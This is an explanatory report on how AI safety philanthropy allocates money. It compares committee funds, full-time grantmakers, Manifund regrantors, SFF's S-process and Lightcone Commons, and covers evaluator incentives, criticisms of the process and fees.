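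The weakness of using experts as fund managers is that they have other jobs, and Bergal found it hard to rely on people whose main responsibilities were elsewhere and who had no manager at the fund. Decisions on urgent applications became unreliable. Rolling applications made this worse, because managers could no longer set aside one busy period for each round. Turnover was high as members went back to their own work. The fund also struggled to recruit, especially in technical research, and Bergal was hesitant to recruit because she was unsure that people doing good research should take on grantmaking as well.

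Because the managers had little time, they also checked grants only lightly. That was reasonable for a $30,000 stipend, but in the 2020 session Oliver Habryka, then one of the managers, said the committee could not evaluate an organisation well enough to justify giving it $1 million a year. Gleave thought the fund might become able to make grants of that size, perhaps by splitting into separate teams for small and large grants.

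A former manager who replied to Bergal wanted a full-time chair, even if that meant choosing someone with less expertise. This manager thought the fund had recruited from too narrow a pool, and had come to doubt a system in which money moved mostly within existing social circles with little supervision. On this view, being close to the field is a danger as well as an advantage, because the people who know the most about a project often also know the people behind it.

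The Transformative AI Fund is designed around full-time staff. EA Funds expects staff who see thousands of applications and follow the results to learn which projects tend to work, spot gaps, and warn grantees about common mistakes. Lundin previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis and has worked in venture capital. EA Funds also set out to hire a full-time associate who would spend more than 80 percent of their time on grants, and someone to run operations across all its funds. It is following the example of its Animal Welfare Fund, which raised much more money after Karolina Sarek became its full-time head and hired a team. That is encouraging evidence about strategy and fundraising, but it doesn't show whether full-time staff pick better grants.

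Most of the new fund's grants will go to technical AI safety and governance, or to supporting fields such as forecasting. It will consider a few grants on other subjects, such as whether AI systems could be sentient, but will fund work on biological and nuclear risks only where they involve AI. EA Funds expects few grants above $300,000 and none above about $1 million. The staff chose open applications because they expect many of their best grants to be for ideas they would not have thought to request. They also expect most grants to achieve little, but an occasional large success to make up for the rest.

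Full-time staff can answer applicants sooner and take responsibility for what happens afterwards. But a small team has fewer points of view than a committee, and its members gradually lose touch with the research. According to Manifund, Lundin was still the team's only full-time member at the start of November 2026, with Parikh and Catherine Low advising part-time. The launch announcement does not include a scoring or voting rule to replace the old one.

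The two positions overlap. Parikh agrees that dedicated staff help greatly with a stream of small grants, and the full-time fund kept Parikh as an adviser. A fund could employ staff to investigate grants and keep deadlines, while paying researchers to spend a few hours judging the hardest cases. The Long-Term Future Fund never really tried this, because its few experts were also doing the administration.

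### Longview's staff and the one-person fund

Full-time staff at Longview Philanthropy look for projects and investigate organisations themselves instead of waiting for applications, though they occasionally publish a call for proposals. Longview had six AI grantmakers at the start of 2026. Its public Emerging Challenges Fund made only six grants in 2025, to groups working on areas such as AI policy in the US and Europe, tests of AI capabilities, and the misuse of AI in biology. If the fund spent all of the $1.5 million it raised that year, its average grant was $250,000, about six times the Long-Term Future Fund's average. Longview's staff would be unlikely to find someone who needs $7,500 to change careers.

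The same staff run Longview's private funds for larger donors, who get reports that Longview doesn't publish. This lets it support confidential or riskier work. Its Frontier AI Fund backed 18 organisations in its first nine months. Longview has also run a private fund for work on digital sentience. Donors to a specialised fund like this are backing its manager's theory of how to advance the cause, as well as the cause itself. On the EA Forum, one commenter endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but expected the sentience fund to spend too much on recruiting people to study today's AI systems and too little on the far future. The fund's manager replied that the far future was the goal, and that building up the field was one of the best ways to influence it.

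The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund takes this furthest. Jueyan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, founded it in 2023 to fill urgent gaps, and it has about one full-time worker. It has raised over $30 million from several donors and made more than 150 grants. The fund has no application form, so Manifund advises people seeking a grant from it to post a proposal on Manifund's platform, where Zhang may see it.

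A fund like this can act quickly because its grants don't require a meeting. But outsiders have little to judge it by, because its website is a placeholder and it publishes no annual accounts of its grants. Manifund's database lists an estimated total of $47 million given by the fund, with only 9 percent of that attributed to particular grants. The fund's grants that pass through Manifund are public and averaged about $100,000 in 2025 and 2026, but they may not be typical of the rest.

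### Regrantors

A fund can also give each part-time expert a budget instead of having them decide as a committee. In 2018, CEA proposed a similar model called "Junior Funds", for less-tested grantmakers with unusual views or useful contacts. Each fund would close unless it attracted enough donors within a year.

The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, tried regranting on a much larger scale in 2022. It gave outside experts budgets to recommend grants. The programme ended when the exchange collapsed that November. The episode provides little evidence about whether regrantors choose well, because the money ran out for reasons unrelated to the grants. It did show how vulnerable a large group of grantmakers can be when they all depend on one source of money. Bergal recalled that the collapse brought more applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund and made each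 decision harder, since there was less money elsewhere.

Manifund began its own programme in 2023. By mid-2026, Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counted 22 regrantors who had made 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million. The average grant was about $15,000, but grants vary widely in size. Between April 2025 and June 2026, Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models, gave $200,000 to Forethought, a research group working on the transition to superintelligent AI. Ryan Kidd gave $500 to someone who urgently needed to travel to a conference, a grant so small that a committee would struggle to justify the time spent on it.

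Regrantors can approach people themselves, as Nanda did with Forethought, and they explain many of their choices in public. Nanda gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship because existing funders seemed to have missed it, which meant their lack of support was not a warning sign. Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney, based on its founder's ability and the opinion of colleagues. Donors can use these explanations to judge each regrantor, which they cannot do with a committee's averaged score.

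Manifund has permissive conflict-of-interest rules that let regrantors fund even their own projects, though it examines those grants more closely before paying. In practice, it relies on public disclosure. For example, Lauren Mangla's public note on giving $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure mentioned that Mangla's employer was working with Lightcone on new projects. The Long-Term Future Fund's later rules would normally have excluded a manager with a close working relationship to the grantee from the decision.

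Regrantors gave away about $2.0 million between April 2025 and June 2026. More than half of it went to eight projects, seven of which had support from at least two regrantors. The regrantors know one another's work and can see one another's grants on the site, so their choices are less independent than the rules allow.

### Are there too few people with political experience?

All these methods depend on who the grantmakers are. In June 2025 the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that had closed for lack of money, argued that grantmakers were overwhelmingly researchers and therefore favoured research over political advocacy. The director reviewed the public biographies and LinkedIn profiles of grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF, and counted people as advocates only if they had worked full-time in politics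 or government for several years, including some experience of trying to persuade others to adopt a position.

Only one person clearly qualified as an advocate. The director counted five close calls as half an advocate each and ten people with minor experience as 15 percent of an advocate each, for a total of 5 advocates (1 + 2.5 + 1.5). The researchers were 15 people with mainly research backgrounds, plus the five close calls and three of the people with minor experience, counted as half a researcher each, for a total of 19 (15 + 2.5 + 1.5). The ratio of researchers to advocates was 3.8 to 1.

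The ratio of researchers to advocates depends heavily on how the five close calls are classified, and some of those were jobs that Longview had not yet filled. The ratio falls to 2.2 if all five are counted as advocates and rises to 8.6 if all five are counted as researchers. Researchers outnumber advocates either way, so the count supports the claim about who the grantmakers are, but it is weaker evidence of bias. The director estimated that the field also had about three researchers for every advocate and thought that the imbalance among grantmakers explained this, but funders have other reasons to avoid advocacy. When Open Philanthropy rejected the centre, it cited the worse tax treatment of 501(c)(4) organisations and the resulting shortage of donors, along with doubts about the centre's political skill and record.

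One defender of Open Philanthropy replied that it regularly consulted people with policy experience, including at the research organisations RAND and CSET, and that its core teams of about ten people could not include a specialist in everything. The director answered that most people at these organisations write papers about policy and have never run a campaign or lobbied a legislator. Another participant thought expertise was worth much more inside the team, where the expert knows the funder's situation and colleagues can insist on an answer. Staff biographies cannot settle whether a funder needs this expertise in-house or can rely on outside advisers, though it matters that outside advisers have no vote.

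The director also wanted funders to publish scoring rules like those used in an earlier job distributing grants for homelessness services. There, a housing programme could earn up to 3 points for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to 8 for providing as many apartments as it had promised. A Long-Term Future Fund manager replied that no functioning fund had formal criteria, which was wrong. The manager's better argument was that the fund deliberately chose managers with different principles. Another grantmaker feared that advocates would do things just to earn points, such as arranging hundreds of useless meetings in Congress. Reductions in AI risk are also much harder to measure than the number of apartments provided. Even so, the director had a point about the fund's scale from -5 to +5, because a score does not reveal the reasons for it. A rejected applicant could learn nothing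 from the score even if the fund disclosed it.

### When only one grantmaker likes a project

Unusual ideas often have a single supporter. The others may have missed something that person saw, or they may have seen a problem with the idea.

At the Long-Term Future Fund, the outcome depended on who else voted. If an investigator gave a project the maximum score of 5 and one colleague gave it 0, the average was 2.5, which met the 2022 threshold but not the August 2023 one. A second 0 lowered the average to 1.7, which would have failed at any time. But if the colleagues were too busy to vote, the project passed on the investigator's 5 alone. At the EA Infrastructure Fund, where the investigator's vote counted double, a 5 from the investigator and a 0 from a colleague averaged 3.3. An enthusiastic investigator's project was therefore more at risk from a few lukewarm scores than from colleagues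 not voting. A supporter who was not the investigator had more difficulty getting a project approved, because the investigator's score came first and shaped the discussion.

Zhang makes most of the Tactical Opportunities Fund's decisions alone, so a project Zhang likes can get money at once, but applicants Zhang turns down have no second manager to approach. The Transformative AI Fund will be in much the same position until Lundin has colleagues. Longview's staff have more options for a project that divides opinion, since they can recommend it to a private fund or to a client who shares their view.

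Regranting is designed to let one person fund a project without waiting for a group to agree. Of the 20 projects that received the most from Manifund's regrantors between April 2025 and June 2026, eight, including Lyptus, had only one regrantor behind them. Thomas Larsen alone gave $40,000 to a theoretical project on how AI systems could represent the world. SFF's speculation grants and the budgets that Lightcone Commons gives its "direct grantors" also let individuals act alone.

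Any one of 22 regrantors can approve a project, even if the other 21 have declined it, so an applicant needs to convince only the most optimistic of them. This works well for a project whose worst outcome is a wasted $10,000. It works poorly for work that could do real damage, such as research that might also speed up dangerous AI, because the person who most underestimates the danger is the most likely to fund it. Manifund can veto grants, but this is a weak safeguard because its policy is to defer to regrantors. A committee that averages scores gives doubters more weight, provided they find the time to vote.

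## How does the S-process divide money among several funders?

In the S-process, several evaluators debate the same applications, then each directs a separate share of the money. The funders decide how large each share is. The method falls between a committee that averages scores, which may reject a project that one member thinks superb, and a regrantor, who can fund that project without convincing anyone. SFF developed the S-process for Jaan Tallinn's giving, and Lightcone Commons now runs its own version. The S stands for "simulation", because the software lets funders see where their money would go if they trusted one evaluator more and another less.

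### From value curves to grants

An evaluator (which SFF calls a "Recommender") gives each applicant a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good the evaluator expects from each further dollar. The curve slopes downwards because the first $50,000 might keep a project's only researcher employed, while the tenth might pay for an assistant the project could manage without. In 2021, evaluators set three numbers for each curve: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how much the curve bent in between.

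The evaluators then take turns. On each turn, the software finds the applicant to whom the evaluator would most value giving another dollar, given what everyone has assigned so far, and assigns that applicant a small sum ($1,000 in the 2021 version). If one evaluator has already funded an applicant generously, the others place less value on giving it more, so they will probably prefer a different applicant. The turns continue until the budgets run out.

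Those budgets come from the funders, who draw a curve for each evaluator. A funder may think that the first $1 million an evaluator directs will do more good than any other use of the money, but expect the same evaluator's fourth million to go to weaker projects. Funders can revise these curves until the end, so evaluators don't know how much they will direct and have to value more grants than they are likely to make. Other donors can use the extra evaluations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) offers them a list of recommendations that went beyond what Tallinn was willing to pay for.

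The calculation can also include money from elsewhere. In the second half of 2023, SFF ran a round alongside Lightspeed Grants, and Tallinn was the largest funder of both. Many applicants applied to both, so Lightspeed set its grant amounts first and SFF entered them as money already given.

The evaluators talk between calculations. They vote on which disagreements to discuss, change their curves, and run the simulation again until the last meeting (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The result doesn't bind the funders, who can adjust the final amounts or support something that no evaluator recommended.

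Since each evaluator has a separate budget, a project can be funded even if only one of them is enthusiastic about it. SFF intended this, and warned that its 2023 list did not represent the evaluators' average opinion. Separate budgets also mean that conflicts of interest hurt applicants less than they did at the Long-Term Future Fund. Under the 2021 rules, an evaluator with a conflict could answer questions about an applicant but not fund it, while any other evaluator who liked the project still could.

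The shape of a curve can matter as much as its starting point. Suppose an evaluator values the first dollar to each of two applicants at 10 and draws both curves as straight lines, one reaching zero at $200,000 and the other at $1 million. If the money runs out when the best remaining use is worth 5, the smaller applicant gets $100,000 and the larger one gets $500,000. So an applicant gains by having a believable plan for a large sum. An evaluator who wants the smaller applicant to get the full $200,000 must bend the line or extend it beyond what the project needs.

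### Splitting the bill at Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons uses a ranking instead of numerical values. Habryka (2026) calls this a "funding order" in *Lightcone Commons*. An evaluator might want to fund project Alpha until the next dollar would do as much good at Beta, then fund both until it would do as much good at Gamma, and so on until the money runs out. Funders can rank projects, evaluators, or a mixture of the two.

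When two funders want to support the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose funder A has $600,000 to give and wants a project to receive up to $100,000, while funder B has $300,000 and wants it to receive up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so A pays $66,667 and B pays $33,333. B then pays the remaining $50,000 alone, for a total of $83,333. If B's budget doubled to $600,000, they would split the first $100,000 equally, so A would pay $50,000 and B would pay $100,000 in total.

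At the end of a round, each funder locks in an amount and an order, and promises to pay within two months. Anyone who doesn't pay cannot take part again. If a funder changes something at the last minute, the others can respond, and the round closes only when every funder has approved their own list. In principle the changes could continue indefinitely, since one funder's choices may depend on the others'. Habryka would then broker a compromise or remove a funder, but thinks this very unlikely to be necessary.

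### When hiding a preference pays

In both versions, an evaluator can sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences. Suppose evaluators X and Y each have $100,000 to assign in blocks of $50,000, and X goes first. Both value project P, but only X values Q and only Y values R.

| Block of $50,000 | P, to X | Q, to X | P, to Y | R, to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Second | 6 | 4 | 8.5 | 3 |
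| Third | 2 | | 2 | |

If both are honest, X starts by giving $50,000 to P, which X values at 10. Y also chooses P, because a second block to P is worth 8.5 to Y, while a first block to R is worth 8. A third block to P is worth 2 to either of them, so X gives its next block to Q and Y gives its next block to R. P ends up with $100,000, and Q and R with $50,000 each. The result is worth 24 to X, with 16 from P and 8 from Q.

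Now suppose X pretends to have no interest in P and gives both blocks to Q. Y gives both of its blocks to P, valuing the first at 9 and the second at 8.5, and has nothing left for R. P and Q get $100,000 each, which is worth 28 to X. P gets as much as before, but Y now pays for all of it. The value of the result to Y has dropped from 25.5 to 17.5, so Y loses twice as much as X gains, if their scales are comparable.

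Lightcone's rule gives the same results in this example, because honest evaluators with equal budgets would split P's $100,000 equally. The funders in the bill-splitting example face the same temptation. If the funder with $600,000 left the project off the list, the other might well pay the full $150,000, and the richer funder would save $66,667.

Hiding a preference is risky, though. If Y doesn't want P, X gets two blocks of Q, worth 12, instead of the one block each of P and Q, worth 18, that honesty would have produced. X could gain 4 or lose 6, so it must be more than 60 percent sure that Y will pay for P. Uncertain budgets make this harder to predict. Y could also threaten to drop P in return, but Y would lose by carrying out the threat, since two blocks of R are worth only 11 to it.

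The main restraint on gaming the process is social. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and has been an SFF evaluator four times, thinks the process is good enough that people can participate honestly and do well. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) says there are ways to game it, but they would be obvious to the others, which would defeat the purpose. The funders set X's budget and would probably cut it if X suddenly lost interest in a project X had praised. According to Mowshowitz, SFF is unusually good at getting people to cooperate and at excluding those who won't.

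This is believable for a dozen people who read one another's notes and hope to be invited back, but it may be less believable for Lightcone Commons. Funding orders there are visible to other evaluators and funders by default, so an evaluator can see what others plan to fund. Evaluators may also ignore subjects outside their expertise, so they can have an innocent reason for leaving a project out. And an evaluator who skips a project because someone else will fund it may only be trying to make the money go further. Nobody has published figures on how often evaluators distort their stated preferences in either system.

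### Grants made before the round

An S-process round is slow, so both systems let individuals pay some applicants early. SFF calls these early payments speculation grants, and the regrantors who make them are called Speculators. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the Speculators, whose combined budget has grown from $4 million when the programme began to about $20 million. Speculators approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026. Most recipients have the money within a month of approval.

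When the round ends, SFF subtracts the speculation grant from the final recommendation. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, had a speculation grant of $95,000 and a final recommendation of $2,035,000, so the round added $1,940,000. If the speculation grant is larger than the recommendation, the applicant keeps the difference. The Secure AI Project had a speculation grant of $520,000 and a recommendation of $383,000, so it kept the extra $137,000. Across the 2025 round, these excesses totalled $0.59 million, compared with about $7.1 million in speculation grants that the evaluators later endorsed.

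A speculation grant is also the usual way into the round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees consideration only to applicants who have received one, and more than 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds came from such applicants. An evaluator can add an application without one, but rarely does. Some of the grants seem intended more to get applicants into the round than to provide emergency funding. The Future Society, an AI governance group, got $10,000 from a Speculator in 2025 and a final recommendation of $336,000. A good deal of the selection therefore happens before the S-process begins, when one person can let an applicant in.

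Lightcone Commons instead has "direct grantors", people who each get a budget from a funder. The funder decides how closely to check their grants, from a personal review to no review. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round also supports it, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget. A grantor can therefore keep reusing the same money by anticipating the round's decisions, but will run out by backing projects that the round rejects. Funders can soften this by partly refunding grants to projects that the round almost supported, or by giving more to grantors whose grants turned out well.

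Reimbursement lets grantors take on urgent cases without using up their budgets, but it rewards them for agreeing with the evaluators. If no evaluator likes a grant, the grantor gets nothing back unless a funder intervenes, even if the grant works very well. It helps that one enthusiastic evaluator is enough to trigger a reimbursement.

### Tracks and the average evaluator

SFF divides its evaluators into tracks. In 2025 and 2026, six served on the Main Track, three on the Freedom Track and three on the Fairness Track. The Freedom Track is meant to prevent AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track to use AI to help people with little power. Applicants can flag their applications for either of these two tracks, but evaluators on any track can recommend any eligible applicant. In 2025 the Freedom evaluators recommended $13.99 million in grants, more than the $11.82 million that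 applications flagged for freedom received from all evaluators combined, so some of their recommendations went to other applications.

SFF also includes an artificial evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, whose curves are the average of all the other evaluators' curves. This in effect adds a consensus vote to a system that favours projects with one enthusiastic supporter. Suppose three evaluators value one project at 10, 0 and 0, and another at 6, 6 and 6. The evaluator who values the first project at 10 will probably fund it, but the second may get nothing because each evaluator values other projects more. The Synthetic Mean Recommender would choose the second project, because its average value is 6, compared with 3.3 for the first.

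Two grants recommended in 2025 show the difference. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations. Of this, $1,561,000 came from Freedom Track evaluators and none from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. The Main Track recommended only $46,000, though MIRI's president, Nate Soares, was one of its evaluators. The fund recommended $919,000 for FAR AI, another research organisation, of which $676,000 came from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. Presumably many evaluators thought well of FAR AI but few put it at the top of their list.

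### What SFF's rounds recommended

The table shows SFF's estimates and final recommendations for its last two main rounds, in millions of dollars. The 2026 results are from Manifund, as of mid-October.

| Evaluators | 2025 estimate | 2025 result | 2026 estimate | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6–12 | 14.97 | 10–20 | 13.49 |
| Freedom Track | 2–4 | 13.99 | 2–4 | 31.22 |
| Fairness Track | 2–4 | 1.80 | 2–4 | 8.02 |
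| Synthetic Mean Recommender | None | 3.58 | None | 10.40 |
| Total | 10–20 | 34.33 | 14–28 | 63.13 |

Tallinn was the only funder in 2025 and accounted for slightly less money in 2026, so all of the growth came from Moskovitz's $29.03 million. SFF recommended 88 grants in 2025 and 115 in 2026, and the average grant rose from about $390,000 to about $550,000. About $9.7 million of the 2025 money depended on recipients raising donations elsewhere. According to the EA Forum post *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), about $29 million of that year's total was for AI and $2.5 million for biosecurity, and the rest was for subjects including fertility, longevity and mathematics.

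The estimates were a poor guide for applicants. The total was 1.7 times the top of the estimated range in 2025 and 2.25 times in 2026. The Freedom Track contributed most to the error. Its three evaluators accounted for almost half of the 2026 money, averaging more than $10 million each, while the six on the Main Track averaged $2.2 million. Funders set these amounts by deciding whose judgement they valued, so they evidently preferred the Freedom evaluators' choices, which an applicant reading the spring announcement would have had no reason to expect.

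SFF first announced $64.58 million for 2026, then lowered the figure by $1.45 million within about two weeks. It also ran three smaller rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with separate evaluators and $2 million to $4 million per round. It planned to announce the results of those rounds by the end of November.

### Complaints from inside the 2026 round

While the funders were still deciding, Stein-Perlman (2026), one of the six Main Track evaluators, published a harsh review of the process titled *SFF is very suboptimal*. Stein-Perlman guessed that SFF's grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget, but thought the organisers were missing many easy improvements. Another evaluator from the same round endorsed the whole post. SFC, the company that runs SFF's rounds, replied with corrections.

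Much of the complaint was about time. SFF told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, but Stein-Perlman found that the compulsory tasks alone took much longer. One task was to glance at 150 to 200 applications in an hour and rate each from 0 to 4, which allows about 20 seconds per application. SFC answered that evaluators had to form an opinion on only 50 proposals and could divide up the deeper investigations. Even so, 30 hours spread over 50 proposals is 36 minutes each, and those hours also had to cover meetings and skimming. SFC confirmed that the pool had grown from about 120 proposals in 2025 to about 200, with the same nominal workload.

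Mowshowitz consistently spends more than 30 hours on a round, sometimes several times more, and said that nobody could keep 200 applications in mind at once. Evaluators also have a reason to exceed the official limit, because those who do more work tend to direct more money.

The software also caused problems. Stein-Perlman complained that it made moving between applications hard and regularly deleted saved work. SFC checked its log of every edit and found one note that had reverted to an older version and three that had lost text. A bug had also made three proposals impossible to rate, but SFC fixed it within a day of hearing about it. This suggests that the damage was smaller than Stein-Perlman feared, although SFC conceded that it does not always meet a high standard.

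A more serious problem is that some curves did not express what the evaluators believed. One experienced evaluator entered curves implying that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, then raised the limit for some applicants after Stein-Perlman objected. The evaluator who endorsed the post thought these might be their own curves, and said the limit made more sense in context. Stein-Perlman suspected that most errors of this kind were subtler and went unnoticed. The algorithm follows the curves as entered, so it carries over any mistakes in them, and these evaluators had little training. Stein-Perlman also thought the evaluators paid too little attention to how soon applicants would run out of money.

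Applicants in 2026 had to wait more than five months between the 22 April deadline and 30 September, when SFF published its recommendations. SFF holds its main round only once a year, and plans can change a great deal in that time. SFC pointed out that speculation grants exist for urgent cases. These can help a project that needs $40,000, but they are less useful to one that can't start hiring until it has a year's budget.

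Stein-Perlman called the application form exceptionally long and thought it discouraged good projects from applying. A reader used to US National Institutes of Health applications, which can exceed 100 pages, found SFF's form easier but repetitive. SFC was reluctant to shorten the form because it expected a shorter one to attract more careless applications, which would take evaluators' time away from the good ones.

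The last complaint was that nobody at SFF follows an applicant from year to year. In a companion post, *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* (2026), Stein-Perlman wrote that SFF has no institutional knowledge and starts again each year with a new group. SFF replied that both statements were exaggerated. Of the 6 to 12 evaluators in each round, 3 to 6 have usually served before, and SFC's permanent staff and the 30 to 40 Speculators also carry knowledge over. That is a good answer to the claim about institutional knowledge, but none of these people is responsible for knowing whether a particular grantee did what it promised.

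Mowshowitz accepted the specific criticisms but still viewed the process positively. The evaluators had better tools than in earlier years, including AI tools, and the applicants were stronger. He would have been glad to see his choices receive far more money than the round had available. The two accounts are compatible, since a round can support good projects while wasting a lot of people's time. Neither shows how the grants turned out. Mowshowitz was also writing to promote Lightcone Commons, where evaluators receive a percentage of the money they direct. Stein-Perlman has since become an evaluator there too.

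### What Lightcone Commons changed

Habryka kept the core of the S-process and removed many of the obligations around it. There are no tracks, and evaluators do not have to attend meetings or look at every application. Applicants do not need a speculation grant to get full consideration. The form has four required sections, on the work, the use of the money, the people involved and the practical details, and applicants can edit it after submitting. The platform also imports recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, a smaller funding programme, so some projects did not have to apply separately.

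To keep the work manageable, Lightcone's staff read each application first. They tag it by subject, give it ratings of one to five stars and attach a score from Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text. Evaluators can ignore all of this, but busy ones will probably start with the highest-rated applications. One reader of the announcement asked whether the staff's own criteria would direct much of the money. The worry is reasonable because Lightcone's filter depends on a small team with a shared view of what is promising, whereas any of SFF's roughly 40 Speculators can let an applicant through.

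Evaluators are also supposed to stay on from round to round. Habryka expects them to spend at least 40 to 50 hours at the start, then 20 to 30 hours each round updating an existing list. Later evaluators will be able to read any comments on an applicant that earlier evaluators have shared. These arrangements partly answer the complaint about institutional memory, and the larger time estimate is more realistic than SFF's. The process still relies on part-time evaluators choosing to follow up on old grants.

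The platform began with a plan for quarterly rounds and now aims for monthly ones. Habryka hopes this will eventually reduce the average wait to two or three weeks. The first round was slower, with applications closing on 23 August and recommendations due two months later.

By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had decided its first grants and posted a report on the round. One recipient, the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, said on 1 November that the platform's funders had collectively decided to give it $275,000. The commitments Habryka listed in July came to about $24 million, including $10 million from Tallinn if others gave as much, and about $5 million from Moskovitz. The round could have reached the $45 million the platform had expected only if existing funders gave much more than they had planned or new ones joined. A second round was due to close in mid-December.

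### S-process or foundation?

A wealthy donor could instead give the money to a foundation with general instructions and intervene only when something seems wrong. Stein-Perlman compared the two approaches without deciding which was better, and attributed most of SFF's problems to poor execution.

Foundations are better placed than S-process evaluators to deal with grantees over time. A foundation can offer money on condition that an organisation hires a finance director or drops a risky project, and can promise support for next year. An S-process evaluator may want the same things, but the organisation has little reason to listen to someone who might direct no money in the next round. Foundations can also keep a grant, and their reasons for it, private. In an S-process, evaluators have to persuade funders and rival evaluators, which takes time and favours projects that are easy to explain.

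A foundation can also decide that something ought to exist and look for people to build it. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post cited the Rockefeller Foundation's role in creating molecular biology as a field. The commenter was trying to do the same on a small scale in reproductive genetics, and said each grant took days or even months of searching and networking. An evaluator would have to do all that unpaid, without knowing whether any funder would pay for the result. Speculators and direct grantors can do some of this work, but another participant thought their budgets were too small for biology projects that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

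Habryka's best argument for the S-process is that it exposes disagreement. A foundation's staff share a reputation, so they have a reason to present a united front to their funder. Evaluators who compete for the same money have a reason to point out flaws in one another's recommendations, and the funder can read the argument. Stein-Perlman was not convinced that this protects funders from being misled. Evaluators who know they are competing may recommend whatever the funders already like, perhaps even more than a foundation's staff would.

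Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on how much attention the funder gives the process. Habryka estimates that a funder needs about 10 hours to choose among unfamiliar evaluators, or about 50 to pick projects directly. A funder who brings a trusted evaluator can finish in two or three hours. Someone who spends 10 hours deciding who should direct $10 million has delegated almost as much as the founder of a foundation. Unlike the founder, though, the funder sees the full list of grants before paying and can choose other evaluators next time without dismissing anyone.

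The S-process therefore suits donors who want several independent opinions on existing organisations that mainly need general support. It also suits people who have recently become rich and don't want to spend years building a foundation. It is a poor fit for donors who mainly want to start new organisations, attach conditions or give privately. Donors can also combine the S-process with a foundation, since Lightcone Commons lets a foundation's staff join as evaluators and split the cost of projects they would have funded anyway. The foundation can still make private and conditional grants outside the round.

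## Who pays for the grantmaking itself?

Choosing grants costs money. A fund that charges donors nothing may cost at least as much to run as one that charges 5 percent, because someone else may be covering its costs.

Up to four costs can reduce the share of a donation that directly funds the work. A payment company charges for processing the donation, and the fund or platform may charge for choosing grantees and paying them. If the project has a fiscal sponsor, the sponsor keeps a share of the project's income. The organisation that does the work may then spend part of the grant on indirect costs, such as rent, insurance and accounting.

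### What each body charges

Suppose the engineer gives $1,000 through Every.org with a US Visa card. The card fee is 2.2 percent plus 30 cents, and sending the money on to the charity costs another 1.5 percent, about $37 in total. With an American Express card the total is about $50. If the engineer connects a bank account instead, Every.org covers the fees. British and Dutch donors can give through Giving What We Can, which adds nothing to what the card and direct debit companies charge and takes bank transfers for free, according to its *What fees are charged on donations?* A small donor can therefore save almost as much by changing how they pay as by avoiding a 5 percent platform fee.

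EA Funds publishes no fee rate for the Transformative AI Fund, either on the fund's page or in the launch announcement, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026). On a help page from about 2020, EA Funds stated that neither CEA nor the fund managers took a fee. In April 2025, Parikh and colleagues promised that money raised by each of the four funds then open would go only to grants. The new fund probably follows the same rule, but a donor who wants to be sure would need to ask.

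Manifund takes 5 percent of donations, as of March 2026. Manifold Markets' *Caleb Austin on Manifund processing EA Funds* contains undated notes from a meeting about whether Manifund could handle EA Funds' payments. The notes list 5 percent of the grant as the usual charge for public grants. They also include a possible larger charge, with 30 percent as an example, for private grants, which Manifund's public website was not built to handle.

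Funders at Lightcone Commons pay 3 percent to the platform and 2 percent to the evaluators on top of their grants. They owe the platform's share even if they send the money to grantees directly. A funder who picks projects without following any evaluator would apparently owe only the 3 percent. Funders who bring an evaluator from their own staff can have the 2 percent waived or paid to the evaluator's employer. Habryka also offers lower rates to funders who move large amounts, but the launch announcement did not specify the amounts or the discounts.

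SFF's organiser, SFC, covers its costs. SFC's main client is Jaan Tallinn, so he presumably pays most of them ultimately. Manifund reports that SFC was advertising three jobs in November 2026, with combined salaries of $600,000 to $850,000 a year. Those salaries alone would equal about 1 percent of the $63.13 million that SFF recommended in its main round.

The fees of general-purpose US charities give an idea of what fiscal sponsorship costs. NOPI keeps 10 percent of all contributions and asks for $350 at the start, according to NOPI's *Is there a "fee" for fiscal sponsorship?*. The Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Givinga Foundation* entry lists a choice between 5 percent of income and a flat $2,500 a year plus 2.5 percent of income. The two options cost the same for a project with an income of $100,000, and the second is cheaper above that. Sponsors differ in how much support they provide,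 and Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) advises projects to weigh the fee against that support and how well the sponsor's mission fits theirs.

| Body | Published charge | Cost out of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | No rate given | Unknown |
| ARM Fund | None, apart from payment fees | $0 |
| Lightcone Commons | 5% on top of grants, less for large funders | $4,762 |
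| Manifund | 5% of donations | $5,000 |
| Givinga Foundation (sponsor) | 5% of income, or $2,500 a year plus 2.5% | $5,000 |
| NOPI (sponsor) | 10% of income, plus $350 once | $10,350 |

### What is left of $100,000

Lightcone Commons adds its 5 percent fee to the grant, while Manifund deducts its 5 percent from the donation. A funder with $100,000 to spend can therefore make $95,238 in grants through Lightcone Commons, with a fee of $4,762, or $95,000 through Manifund. The difference is only $238, but it grows with the rate. A 50 percent fee would take a third of the total if added to the grant and half if deducted from the donation.

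Direct costs are the costs of the project itself, such as a researcher's salary. Funders and universities normally state indirect costs as a percentage of direct costs, so indirect costs work like a fee added on top.

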